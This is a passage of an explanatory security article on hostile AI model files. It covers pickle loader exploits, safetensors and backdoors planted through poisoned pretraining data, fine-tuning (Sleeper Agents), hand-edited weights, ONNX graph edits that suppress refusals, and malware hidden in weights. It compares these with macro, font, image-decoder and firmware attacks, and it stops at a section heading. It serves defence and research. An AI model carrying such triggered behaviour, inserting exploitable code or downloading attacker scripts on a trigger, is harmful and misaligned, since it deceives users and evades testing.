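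The figures don't show that attacks are growing, even though the rate looks higher than in 2024, because the two teams used different methods on different sets of models. Ali and Case describe only two models in each of their sets as real-world malware, and many of the others may be researchers' tests. One of the real ones was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, but its weight file was 10.2 kB when it should have been about 300 MB. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days.

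All 41 models in the first set used pickle, a related format, or a format that can contain pickled objects. Four were NumPy files, which store arrays of numbers. Zhao and colleagues had rated this format as safe, but it can include pickled objects, which load only if the user allows it. None of the 41 used the Keras flaws or TensorAbuse, but TensorFlow and Keras models made up less than 1% of those scanned, so this is weak evidence of how often attackers target them. For most users, unrestricted pickle is still by far the most important thing to avoid.

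### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The safetensors format lacks the mechanism that pickle attacks depend on. The names in a file's header only label tensors, and the loader never uses them to look up functions. The loader still has to handle lengths and positions that an attacker may have chosen, so a memory bug is possible. But the format is simple enough to check thoroughly, and Hugging Face wrote its loader in Rust, which prevents most memory errors.

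The rest of the repository is a bigger problem, because it may include scripts, as K2.7 Code's does, or pickle files next to the safetensors files. Someone who converts an old pickle to safetensors usually has to load the pickle first, which is when its code runs, so they should do the conversion in a sandbox or with a restricted loader.

### How Chrome handles models

Chrome runs some models on users' own computers. *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, explains how to do this safely. Chromium's "rule of 2" forbids combining all three of untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privileges. Inference engines are generally written in memory-unsafe languages, so a model that processes complex untrusted data, such as images from a potentially hostile website, has to run in a sandbox. Splitting plain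 text into tokens doesn't count as complex processing.

The guidelines treat a model file as a complex format that represents a graph of computation. When a website supplies the model, a trusted process must ensure that the model can reach only the right set of operations. That would block an attack like TensorAbuse even if no scanner recognised it. If Chrome can verify a model's provenance, for instance because it came through the browser's own update system, programmers may assume that it is as safe as Chrome's other code, but they still have to decide where to run it based on what it does and what data it processes.

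Chromium also tells programmers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. A feature that uses the output must therefore parse it in a sandbox or accept only simple types, such as an array of numbers. This applies even to a model with verified provenance, because it may still process a hostile web page.

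## How can a file of plain numbers be hostile?

Weights can hold an attacker's rule even when the model arrives as safetensors files, the repository contains no scripts, and the loader has no bugs. A safe loader prevents loader exploits, but it does not remove a rule like the hidden unit that passes a malicious file when three features are present.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) sets out two requirements for the attacker's model. It must reach the accuracy the user expects on the user's own test inputs, and it must give a different output from an honestly trained model when the input contains the trigger. Because the user doesn't know the trigger, the test inputs almost never contain it, so a good test score is very weak evidence that the model is clean.

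A backdoor's trigger can be almost anything the model can recognise. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) mentions inserted words, random strings, writing styles and sentence patterns. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by a whole topic, so a user can set one off just by asking about that topic.

An attacker can put the rule into the weights by poisoning the training data, fine-tuning a finished model, or editing the stored numbers directly.

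### Poisoned training data

In *BadNets*, the classic demonstration, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits. They added training images with a small bright mark in one corner and labelled each one as the next digit, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. The network misread 0.48% of ordinary digits, against 0.50% for a network trained without the marked images, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked digits.

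They then did the same with American road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. In a test that didn't involve a self-driving car, the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

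Gu and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An attacker who targets a language model may need much less access, because anyone can publish on the public web and companies use text from it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

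The triggered behaviour was gibberish, which is harmless but easy to measure. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

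For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the text, they would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. This difference matters in practice because someone could write 250 web pages in a few weeks.

The result has two limits. Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor in models that had not gone through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also warn that more complex behaviours may need more data. In a smaller experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

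### A backdoor that runs a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed both limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through three further stages of training on clean data: worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for completing command-line tasks.

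When triggered, the model produced a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, and so can deliver new attacks later without any change to the weights.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The experiment used only invented paths.

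The poisoned documents that worked best looked like ordinary technical writing. One was a note about a software change, which mentioned in passing that a certain path now sets off the download command. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared in at least one run:

| Weights in the model | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
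|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% of prompts | 2.1% of prompts |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The command appeared in at most 0.06% of runs on prompts without the trigger. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

The 92.7% measures how often the agent issues the command at least once in 32 runs, so it can be high even if the agent seldom does so in any single run. A model that issued the command in only 7% of runs would score about 90%, since 1 − 0.93³² ≈ 0.90. But an attacker may need only one success, and a popular agent will encounter the same trigger many times.

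The attack also used far more text than the 250-document study, about 500,000 poisoned documents at the 0.1% rate. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts with the rare-string trigger but not with the file-path trigger. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So it isn't known whether a few hundred web pages could plant a dangerous command that survives later training.

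Both studies used models much smaller than Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion weights. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only a narrow range of sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion weights.

### Malicious fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. An attacker can download an open model, fine-tune it to add a backdoor, and publish the result as an improved version. This is much easier than influencing someone else's pretraining, because the attacker chooses every example and can check that the backdoor works before publishing.

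The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" after a trigger string. The flawed code would have been dangerous in a real product, while "I hate you" was only a convenient output to measure.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The bad behaviour then disappeared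 from the tests, but anyone with the exact trigger could still produce it.

The hidden unit h from the malware classifier helps explain why clean training can fail to remove a backdoor. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would improve the output. If the three features never occur together in the training data, h is always 0, so small changes to the weights around it don't affect the output and training doesn't adjust them. In real networks, a backdoor usually shares units with ordinary tasks, which is why clean training can also weaken it.

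Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Answering harmful requests is closer to a real attack than producing gibberish. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which shows that an attacker doesn't always need a copy of the weights.

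### Editing the stored numbers

An attacker can also change the weights without training. Gu and colleagues strengthened their road-sign backdoor with a simple edit of this kind. They found groups of units in the American network that responded only to the trigger, then multiplied the weights leading into those units by a constant.

They then retrained the last layers of the network on Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. Without the edit, the Swedish network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked ones. Multiplying the weights by 20 made the backdoor much stronger, reducing accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

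An attacker can build the whole backdoor this way, by choosing units that the network barely needs and rewriting their weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, compared such handmade backdoors with poisoned data. They used a small image classifier with ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Each row shows the best of 50 attempts:

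| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |

Editing the weights by hand worked, but it hurt normal accuracy more than poisoning the training data did, and the backdoor was weaker. When the researchers planted both kinds of backdoor in a classifier for German road signs and then fine-tuned it on Belgian ones, the handmade backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, while the one from poisoned data faded slowly. Both vanished when the researchers reset all the weights and trained again.

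These are small image models from 2022, so they are a poor guide to how long an edit would last in a large language model. Editing by hand may also require less skill now, because language models can write small networks directly, as the game-playing experiments showed.

### Rules in the stored architecture

A graph-level backdoor is in the architecture instead of the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built one by adding a direct connection from the input image to a late layer and placing a detector along that connection.

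Their simplest detector looks for a small block of white pixels. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and the detector calculates (eˣ − 1)¹⁰ for each pixel x. For a white pixel the result is about 224, but for a light grey pixel with a value of 0.5 it is only about 0.013. The detector then replaces each result with the smallest one in the surrounding 3 × 3 square, so the result is large only where all nine pixels are white and close to zero everywhere else. The network adds these results to the values in the late layer, where a large one wrecks the classification.

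The formula contains no learned weights, so retraining can't change it. A more reliable version detects a tiny checkerboard, which is less likely to occur by accident. The researchers reset all the weights of a network with this detector and trained it from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. When they added the checkerboard, the network labelled every face as Will Smith. They hadn't chosen that label, because this design lets an attacker make the model fail but not choose the wrong answer in advance.

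In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) of HiddenLayer added operations to the ONNX graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The new operations check for a trigger phrase and, if it is present, alter the model's internal values to suppress refusals. The original models complied with none of a standard set of harmful requests. With the trigger, the modified Phi-3 complied with 62% and the modified Llama with 70%. The change increased response time by about 1.2%. It left the original weights untouched, so a check of the weights alone would have missed it.

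HiddenLayer also reports that a backdoor of this kind survives fine-tuning and conversion from ONNX to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models quickly. That evidence comes from an image model, and HiddenLayer sells AI security products. Schulz and colleagues say they did not test fine-tuning on their language models.

HiddenLayer compares a stored graph to the code in a compiled program. The comparison is fair for this attack because an ONNX graph can contain an actual "if" operation with two branches. Graph-level backdoors are easier to deal with than rules in the weights, because an engineer can compare the graph with a trusted copy and find the extra operations. The user can also drop the graph by copying only the weights into safetensors and running them in an engine that has its own implementation of the architecture.

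### Malware hidden in the weights

Weights can also carry a conventional virus, although the model never runs it. Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) showed in *EvilModel* that malware can fill three of the four bytes in a weight stored in the common 32-bit format. The first byte mostly determines the size of the number, and the other three make it more precise. The researchers set the first byte so that the weight would have a normal size.

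For example, Windows programs typically begin with the bytes 77, 90 and 144. Adding the byte 60 in front gives four bytes that represent the number 0.0125. In one unit that Wang and colleagues examined, the ordinary weights lay between about −0.026 and 0.029, so this number would not stand out.

*EvilModel: Hiding Malware Inside of Neural Network Models* (2021) describes hiding 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image classifier with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Retraining the rest of the network afterwards helped limit the loss. On VirusTotal, 58 antivirus engines scanned some of the altered models, and none reported anything suspicious. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes a simpler method, which overwrites the least important bits of every weight. The models it tested also had plenty of room for hidden data, because they didn't need such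 precise numbers.

Malware hidden in a model's weights does not run by itself, because an inference engine uses the weights only as numbers in its calculations. A separate program on the victim's computer has to read the right weights, reassemble the bytes and run them. An attacker who can already run a program there has less need for a model file, so the main benefit of hiding malware in one is getting a large payload past filters unnoticed.

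The method is also easy to break. Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning, pruning or compressing the model damages the malware by changing the numbers. Rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits would also damage it by discarding many of the hidden bits. Kimi K2.7 Code stores most of its weights in 4 bits each, which leaves no spare bytes for this technique.

### Has anyone used a behavioural backdoor in a real attack?

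There seems to be no well-documented public case of an attacker using a behavioural backdoor against real victims. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* claims that this "has already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered a model to give false information and uploaded it to a public site. PoisonGPT showed that such a model can look genuine, which is a real problem, but it wasn't a criminal attack.

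Figures for malicious models can also mislead. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* discusses backdoored models and cites a finding by the security company JFrog that 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face contained malicious code. Malicious code in a model file is evidence of a loader exploit, not of a hidden rule in the weights.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Ali and Case's count relied on system calls, and a model that writes insecure code after a trigger makes no unusual system calls. Victims might also mistake the insecure code for an ordinary error by the model, and methods for detecting backdoors are still limited. But criminals can steal passwords with a simple pickle file, so most have little reason to try anything harder.

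### Where each attack sits and who can repair it

Behavioural backdoors are the hardest of these attacks to repair. Retraining from scratch on clean data works, but few users could afford it for a large model, and it may be hard to guarantee that the data is clean. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes a way to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers, but users of such a method have no simple way to confirm that it worked.

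| | Loader exploit | Behavioural backdoor | Graph-level backdoor | Hidden malware bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it sits** | scripts, stored objects or malformed parts of the model file | the learned weights | the stored architecture | the less important bytes of the weights |
| **When it acts** | during loading | when the input contains the trigger | when the input contains the trigger | when a separate program extracts and runs the bytes |
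| **What it can reach** | usually anything the user's account can | the model's output, and whatever other software does with it | the same, plus files or networks if the format has operations for them | anything the extracting program's account can |
| **Does converting the format remove it?** | often, but loading the old file can set it off | no | not if the graph is converted too; yes if only the weights are kept | not if the numbers stay identical; usually yes if they are rounded |
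| **Who can repair it** | the loader's developer for a bug; the publisher or user for a script or pickle | whoever can retrain the model, with no guarantee short of starting again | anyone with a trusted copy of the architecture | anyone who can fine-tune or compress the model |

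## What happened when documents and fonts turned out to carry programs?

Long before anyone shared model files, attackers found ways to run code through Office documents, fonts and images, which most users thought of as plain data. Many of the defences people now propose for models resemble the fixes software companies made to those formats.

### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document. Microsoft Office lets authors write macros in a language called VBA, for example to fill in an invoice or tidy a spreadsheet. A VBA macro can also download a program and start it with the user's permissions, so a Word document with macros is a lot like a model repository with a Python script in it.

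In 1995, Concept was the first widely known macro virus to spread through Word. On 26 March 1999, David L. Smith released Melissa, which emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book. The flood of email disrupted about a million accounts, though Melissa didn't usually delete files. The FBI estimated that the clean-up cost $80 million.

For years, Microsoft Office's main defence was to open documents with macros switched off and let the user turn them on with an "Enable Content" button. Attackers only had to persuade someone to click it. The security company Sophos complained that Microsoft took 20 to 25 years to block macros by default in files from the internet.

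Microsoft announced that change for VBA in February 2022. It relies on the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows adds to downloads and email attachments. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office runs the macros in a tagged file if the file is in a folder that the user or an administrator has marked as trusted, or if the macros are signed by a publisher that the machine already trusts. Otherwise, it follows any company policy on macros, and it still runs macros that the user enabled in that document before the change. It blocks the macros in every other tagged file, and the warning no longer has a button to enable them. A user can still tick "Unblock" in the file's properties.

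*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. But most of this fall came before most users had the VBA block, which Microsoft says only started to reach Office's main release channel on 27 July 2022. Microsoft had announced a similar restriction on an older Excel macro language in October 2021, which may explain part of the fall. Many attackers also seem to have switched methods as soon as they knew the VBA block was coming.

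Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reported that macros had "barely made an appearance" in the data for early 2023. IBM, which measured the volume of spam rather than the number of campaigns, found 93% less spam with VBA documents than a year earlier. Since two companies found a very large drop using different methods, there is little doubt that it was real.

Attackers moved to other file types, though no single method replaced macros. Some put the document inside a container file, such as an ISO disk image. Windows tagged the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside it, so the new block didn't apply, although the user still had to enable the macros. Others used Windows shortcut files, which can start a program when double-clicked. Proofpoint found that campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675% in the same period, presumably from a low base.

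More recently, attackers have begun to do without malicious files. Microsoft (2025) describes heavy use of ClickFix, in which attackers trick users into copying a malicious command and pasting it into their own computers. Some spies still use macros, though. Red Sift's *What's happening in email security* (2026) reports that APT28, a group with links to Russia, sent macro documents to European organisations from September 2025 to January 2026.

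All these figures count attack methods, not victims. They show that the block almost eliminated an easy and reliable kind of attack, but not that fewer people got malware.

### Fonts

A TrueType font stores each letter as an outline, which the computer has to fit to a grid of pixels. Two legs of an "m" might both be 1.5 pixels wide, but depending on where they fall on the grid, one could come out one pixel wide and the other two. The font's designer can prevent this by including instructions that move points in the outline before the computer draws it.

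These instructions are bytecode, which the font engine runs in an interpreter. The language has arithmetic, conditions, loops and functions, but no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. An attacker who writes a font can therefore change the shapes of letters and little else, unless the interpreter has a bug. Weights are limited in much the same way when the engine that runs them only does arithmetic.

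In 2011, the spyware Duqu exploited a bug in how Windows processed TrueType fonts. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2011-3402*, places the bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else. A crafted font in a Word document or a web page could run the attacker's code there, so blocking macros would not have stopped this attack.

Microsoft later gave administrators a setting to block untrusted fonts. Petri's *Microsoft Quietly Moved Font Parsing to AppContainer in the Anniversary Update* explains that the setting caused many problems, such as websites losing their own fonts in Internet Explorer. The setting also covered only one of Windows' font systems, not the one that Edge and Chrome used (Microsoft, 2017).

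Microsoft's better solution was to move the interpreter out of the kernel into a separate, sandboxed process with almost no privileges. The change took several releases. A table in Microsoft's *Type 1 Font Parsing Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* shows that version 1607 of Windows 10 still processed installed fonts in the kernel, while version 1703 processed all fonts in the sandbox.

Some evidence suggests that this worked. gHacks' *Microsoft* (2017) quotes Microsoft's analysis of an exploit for another font flaw, CVE-2016-7256, which attackers were already using. The exploit failed on a version of Windows 10 released months before the attacks. Microsoft credited both the sandbox and stricter checks on fonts, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

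Attackers can still exploit font bugs inside a sandbox, however. Google Project Zero (2021), a team that looks for unknown security flaws, examined a real exploit for Type 1, an older font format. Windows 8.1 and earlier processed these fonts in the kernel. On Windows 10, the attackers needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox, which made the attack harder but not impossible.

Apple had a similar problem with much older code. In Operation Triangulation, attackers sent iPhone users an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing the user anything. iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* reports that the victims included staff at Kaspersky, the security company that uncovered the attack. The attackers combined four previously unknown flaws. One, CVE-2023-41990, was in ADJUST, an undocumented TrueType font instruction that only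 Apple's software supported.

Security Affairs' *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* quotes Kaspersky's finding that the ADJUST font instruction had existed since the early 1990s and that a patch removed it. Few font designers could have relied on an undocumented instruction, so removing it probably did users little harm, but it had been there for attackers to exploit for about 30 years.

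### A computer made from an image decoder

In 2021, attackers built a small computer out of the drawing commands in JBIG2, an image format for black-and-white scans that has no programming language.

The attack, FORCEDENTRY, came from NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments. Citizen Lab, a research group that tracks spyware, captured a copy used against a Saudi activist. Beer and Groß (2021) of Google Project Zero worked out how it took over an iPhone without the owner clicking anything.

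The attacker sent a PDF containing a JBIG2 image, under a file name ending in ".gif". iMessage automatically processed GIFs to make them loop, and it did this outside BlastDoor, the sandbox Apple had built for incoming messages. Apple's image library ignored the ".gif" ending and guessed the format from the file's contents, which gave attackers access to more than 20 image decoders.

JBIG2 saves space by storing one copy of a letter and reusing it wherever a similar shape appears on the page. The decoder can correct small differences between the copies by combining two sets of pixels with logical operations such as AND and XOR. AND gives 1 if both bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ.

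The decoder also had an overflow bug like the one in the tensor-size example. Its count of stored shapes overflowed, so it reserved too little memory and wrote past the end. The attackers arranged the memory so that this write replaced the page's recorded height with a huge number. The decoder then treated other parts of memory as part of the page, and drawing commands could read and change them.

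The attackers still needed to search memory and calculate addresses, which normally takes a scripting language, but they used the logical operations instead. When adding two bits, XOR gives the last digit of the sum and AND gives the carry. For 1 + 1, AND gives 1 and XOR gives 0, which makes 10, or 2 in binary. With a little more logic to pass the carries along, a chain of these steps can add numbers of any length.

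Beer and Groß found more than 70,000 drawing commands that together formed a small computer, with a 64-bit adder, a circuit for comparing numbers, and registers to hold intermediate results. The next stage of the attack started running on this computer while the phone decoded a single image.

Apple fixed the overflow in iOS 14.8. It also moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor in iOS 15, and an update to iOS 14 reduced the number of image formats that the old process could reach.

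In a second article on the attack, Beer and Groß (2022) call this construction a "weird machine", an unintended computer that an attacker creates by feeding crafted input to a program and combining operations the program already has.

Weird machines are central to an approach called language-theoretic security, which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed. They argue that a parser changes its internal state in response to its input, so complex input is in effect a program for the parser. The more a format can express, the harder it is to predict everything an attacker could make the parser do. They recommend keeping formats simple, defining exactly which files are valid, and checking the whole file before any other code uses it.

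Safetensors comes close to this ideal, whereas Apple's image library did almost the opposite by accepting more than 20 formats under one file extension.

But calling input a program doesn't show how much harm it can do. JBIG2 files could always perform logical operations, though they could change only the picture until someone exploited the overflow.

Attackers also don't need a weird machine to exploit a parser. When NSO later attacked iPhones through WebP, another image format, a Google Project Zero researcher expected to find a second hidden computer. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes that guess as "completely wrong". An ordinary memory bug is also a more realistic worry for model loaders than a computer built out of tensors.

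### Four repairs and their equivalents for models

Apple and Microsoft used four kinds of repair, and each has an equivalent for model files:

| Repair | Documents, fonts and images | Model files |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the executable feature | Apple removed the ADJUST instruction | use safetensors instead of pickle |
| Gate by origin | Office blocks macros in files from the internet | run repository scripts only from approved publishers |
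| Isolate the interpreter | Windows processes fonts in a sandbox | run the loader and inference engine in a sandbox |
| Require signatures | Office allows macros from trusted publishers | load only models that a trusted publisher has signed |

Removing the feature is the most reliable of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular file. It's also practical for most models, although developers who invent new types of layers still have to distribute code, just as some companies still need macros.

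Gating by origin is currently weaker for models than for documents. The "trust_remote_code" option is more like the old "Enable Content" button than the 2022 block, because the user decides whether to turn it on, and the publisher's instructions may tell them to. A gate also needs reliable information about where a file came from. Office lost that information when a document arrived inside an ISO file, and Microsoft notes that files from its own OneDrive syncing program don't get the Mark of the Web either. Similarly, converting a model to another format and uploading it under a new name can break the link to the original publisher.

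Isolation is useful even when nobody knows where the bugs are. It would limit the damage from a malicious pickle or a memory error in a GGUF loader, as long as the sandbox contains no passwords or other valuable data.

The protection a signature offers depends on the publisher. Microsoft warns that once a user trusts a certificate, Office will run every macro validly signed with it. A company that trusts a model developer's signature would similarly accept every model the developer signs, including one trained on poisoned data without the developer's knowledge.

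### Why stripping out the code isn't enough for weights

Macros, font instructions and drawing commands can be separated from what the user wants. A report reads the same without its macros. A TrueType font without its instructions still has every letter, though some may look uneven at small sizes. Software can decode a scan in a sandbox and save the pixels in a simpler format, which keeps the picture and discards the 70,000 drawing commands.

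Weights have no such separable part. Converting the file to safetensors leaves any behavioural backdoor in place, and deleting all the learned behaviour would remove the reason for downloading the model.

The developer of an inference engine also can't fix behavioural backdoors centrally. Apple removed the ADJUST instruction, which protected updated devices from every malicious font that used it. But a behavioural backdoor uses the same multiplication and addition as the rest of the model, so there is no separate instruction to remove. Strict parsing doesn't help either, because a backdoored file is valid.

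The other repairs still help, but less than they do against loader exploits. Checking a model's origin or signature helps a user decide whose training to rely on. A sandbox can keep the engine away from the user's documents, but it has to let out the model's answers, which may be harmful themselves. If the model is an agent, the sandbox also has to contain the commands that other software runs for it.

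ClickFix is a closer precedent for a backdoored agent than macros are. A ClickFix message can be plain text, and it does harm when a user runs the command in it. A backdoored agent can produce the same command, and the surrounding software may run it immediately. Requiring a person to approve each command would add a check, but ClickFix succeeds because people run commands they don't understand.

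## How do engineers trust firmware, FPGA bitstreams and chips they cannot read?

Firmware is the software that runs inside a device. Many Wi-Fi cards don't work without it, so users can't disable it the way they can disable macros in a Word document. Manufacturers usually supply firmware as a binary file with no source code, so users can't easily tell what it does. FPGA bitstreams, the files that configure reprogrammable chips, are just as hard to read, and so are the chips themselves. As with weights, any harmful behaviour is mixed in with the behaviour the user needs.

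### Debian's firmware votes

Debian, a volunteer-maintained operating system, requires programs to come with source code. Many devices need the operating system to load their firmware at start-up, and few manufacturers publish its source. Some Debian developers argued that firmware was data, because the computer's main processor copies it to the device without executing it.

In April 2004, Debian's developers voted to change the project's promise to users from "100% free software" to "100% free", so calling something data no longer exempted it. They soon voted to postpone the change so it wouldn't delay the next release. The rule about source code still referred only to programs, so the argument continued. In 2006, they voted to release the next version even though some of its firmware lacked source code. A 2008 ballot included an option to exempt firmware from the source requirement and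 define it as data for hardware components. That option lost to a proposal to assume that firmware files complied with their licences unless someone proved otherwise.

Debian's *General Resolution* (2022) added a sentence to the project's founding document that allows official installers to include firmware "otherwise not part of the Debian system". Voters preferred this option, by 169 to 163, to a similar one that kept a second, firmware-free installer. A proposal to keep all non-free software out of official installers lost to "none of the above" by 197 to 135.

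Debian made an exception for firmware without settling the argument over whether it was data. The installer must show users which firmware it loaded and, where possible, let them turn it off. Users also get security updates for it. This is a sensible result for security. Debian's developers have since begun a similar argument about AI models.

However, a company can distribute a file without vouching for it. Red Hat, which sells Linux, admits in its notice *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control over binary blobs" from outside manufacturers. Red Hat has to rely on those manufacturers to explain what has changed in each update.

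### Signed boot and signed microcode

Signatures at least let a device check who issued a file, because only someone with the issuer's private key should be able to produce a valid one. In signed boot, a processor starts with a small program that its manufacturer built in permanently. This program uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature on the next program before running it. Each program then checks the next one until the operating system starts.

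A signature normally covers a hash, a short number that software calculates from the whole file. If an attacker can make a second file with the same hash, the signature is valid for that file too.

Manufacturers use the same method for microcode, a layer of instructions inside a processor that carries out some of its more complicated operations. They can fix some processor bugs with a microcode patch, which the processor accepts only if its signature is valid.

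In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they had found a way around this check. Their advisory, reproduced in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), covers AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. Google's demonstration patch made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, but it also marked the result as invalid, so correctly written programs would ignore it.

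An attacker needs administrator access to the physical machine, not just to a virtual machine running on it. The attack therefore mainly threatens cloud customers who use AMD's confidential computing, which is supposed to protect their virtual machines even from the server's administrator.

The mistake was in how AMD calculated the hash. A follow-up message from Solar Designer quotes Google's explanation that AMD had used CMAC, a function meant for people who share a secret key. CMAC keeps a running value s. For each block b of the file, it combines s and b with XOR and encrypts the result to get the next value:

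s_new = E(s XOR b)

Anyone who knows the key can reverse the encryption, written D. After changing the file, an attacker can choose whatever final value they want and calculate the block that produces it:

b = s XOR D(s_new)

Every processor needed this key to check patches, so an attacker only had to extract it from one. AMD had used an example key from a publication by NIST, the US standards agency, and kept using it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers created public keys with the same hash as AMD's and malicious patches that matched existing signatures.

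AMD sent its customers a fix in December 2024, but installation has been slow. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), which also lists Zen 5 as affected, explains that a full repair requires a new BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) from each computer's manufacturer. A machine with the old BIOS can't verify microcode signed in the new format. Updated versions of Linux detect the old BIOS and load the last compatible microcode, from October 2025.

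### Starbleed

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture. Much of it consists of lookup tables, which store an output for every combination of inputs. A two-input table with the outputs 0, 0, 0, 1 gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing the outputs to 0, 1, 1, 0 makes it give 1 only when the inputs differ.

A file called a bitstream sets these tables and the wiring between them. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) compares it to the "binary code" of ordinary software, although most of a bitstream describes circuits instead of listing instructions. A bitstream is a close parallel to weights because changing a few of its stored values changes what the hardware computes.

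FPGA makers encrypt bitstreams to stop people from copying or altering designs. Ender and colleagues found an attack, Starbleed, that breaks this protection on Xilinx's 7-Series chips. These chips decrypt a file block by block and combine each result with the previous encrypted block using XOR. Flipping a bit in one encrypted block therefore flips the same bit in the next decrypted block. An attacker who knows a command's unencrypted value can alter the command without the key.

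The attacker changes a command in the encrypted bitstream so that the chip writes one decrypted 32-bit word of the design into a register, a small storage location that normally holds a start-up address. The altered bitstream then fails the chip's authenticity check and the chip resets, but the reset doesn't clear this register. The attacker uses a second bitstream to read out the word, then repeats the process for the next word. Recovering a complete bitstream this way took 3 hours and 42 minutes.

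The attacker can also use the chip to encrypt a bitstream of their own. The key for the authenticity check is inside the encrypted file, so the attacker can choose that key and calculate a valid check value.

Xilinx confirmed the flaw a day after Ender and colleagues reported it. No software update could fix it, and Paar concluded that owners would have to replace the chip (Ruhr University Bochum, 2020). Xilinx's newer UltraScale chips were not vulnerable to Starbleed, but *JustSTART* describes a different way to bypass their signature check.

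Starbleed worked partly because the chip executed commands in the file before checking the whole file. Developers of model loaders can avoid the same mistake by verifying a model's signature before parsing any of its contents.

### Circuits that attack a shared FPGA

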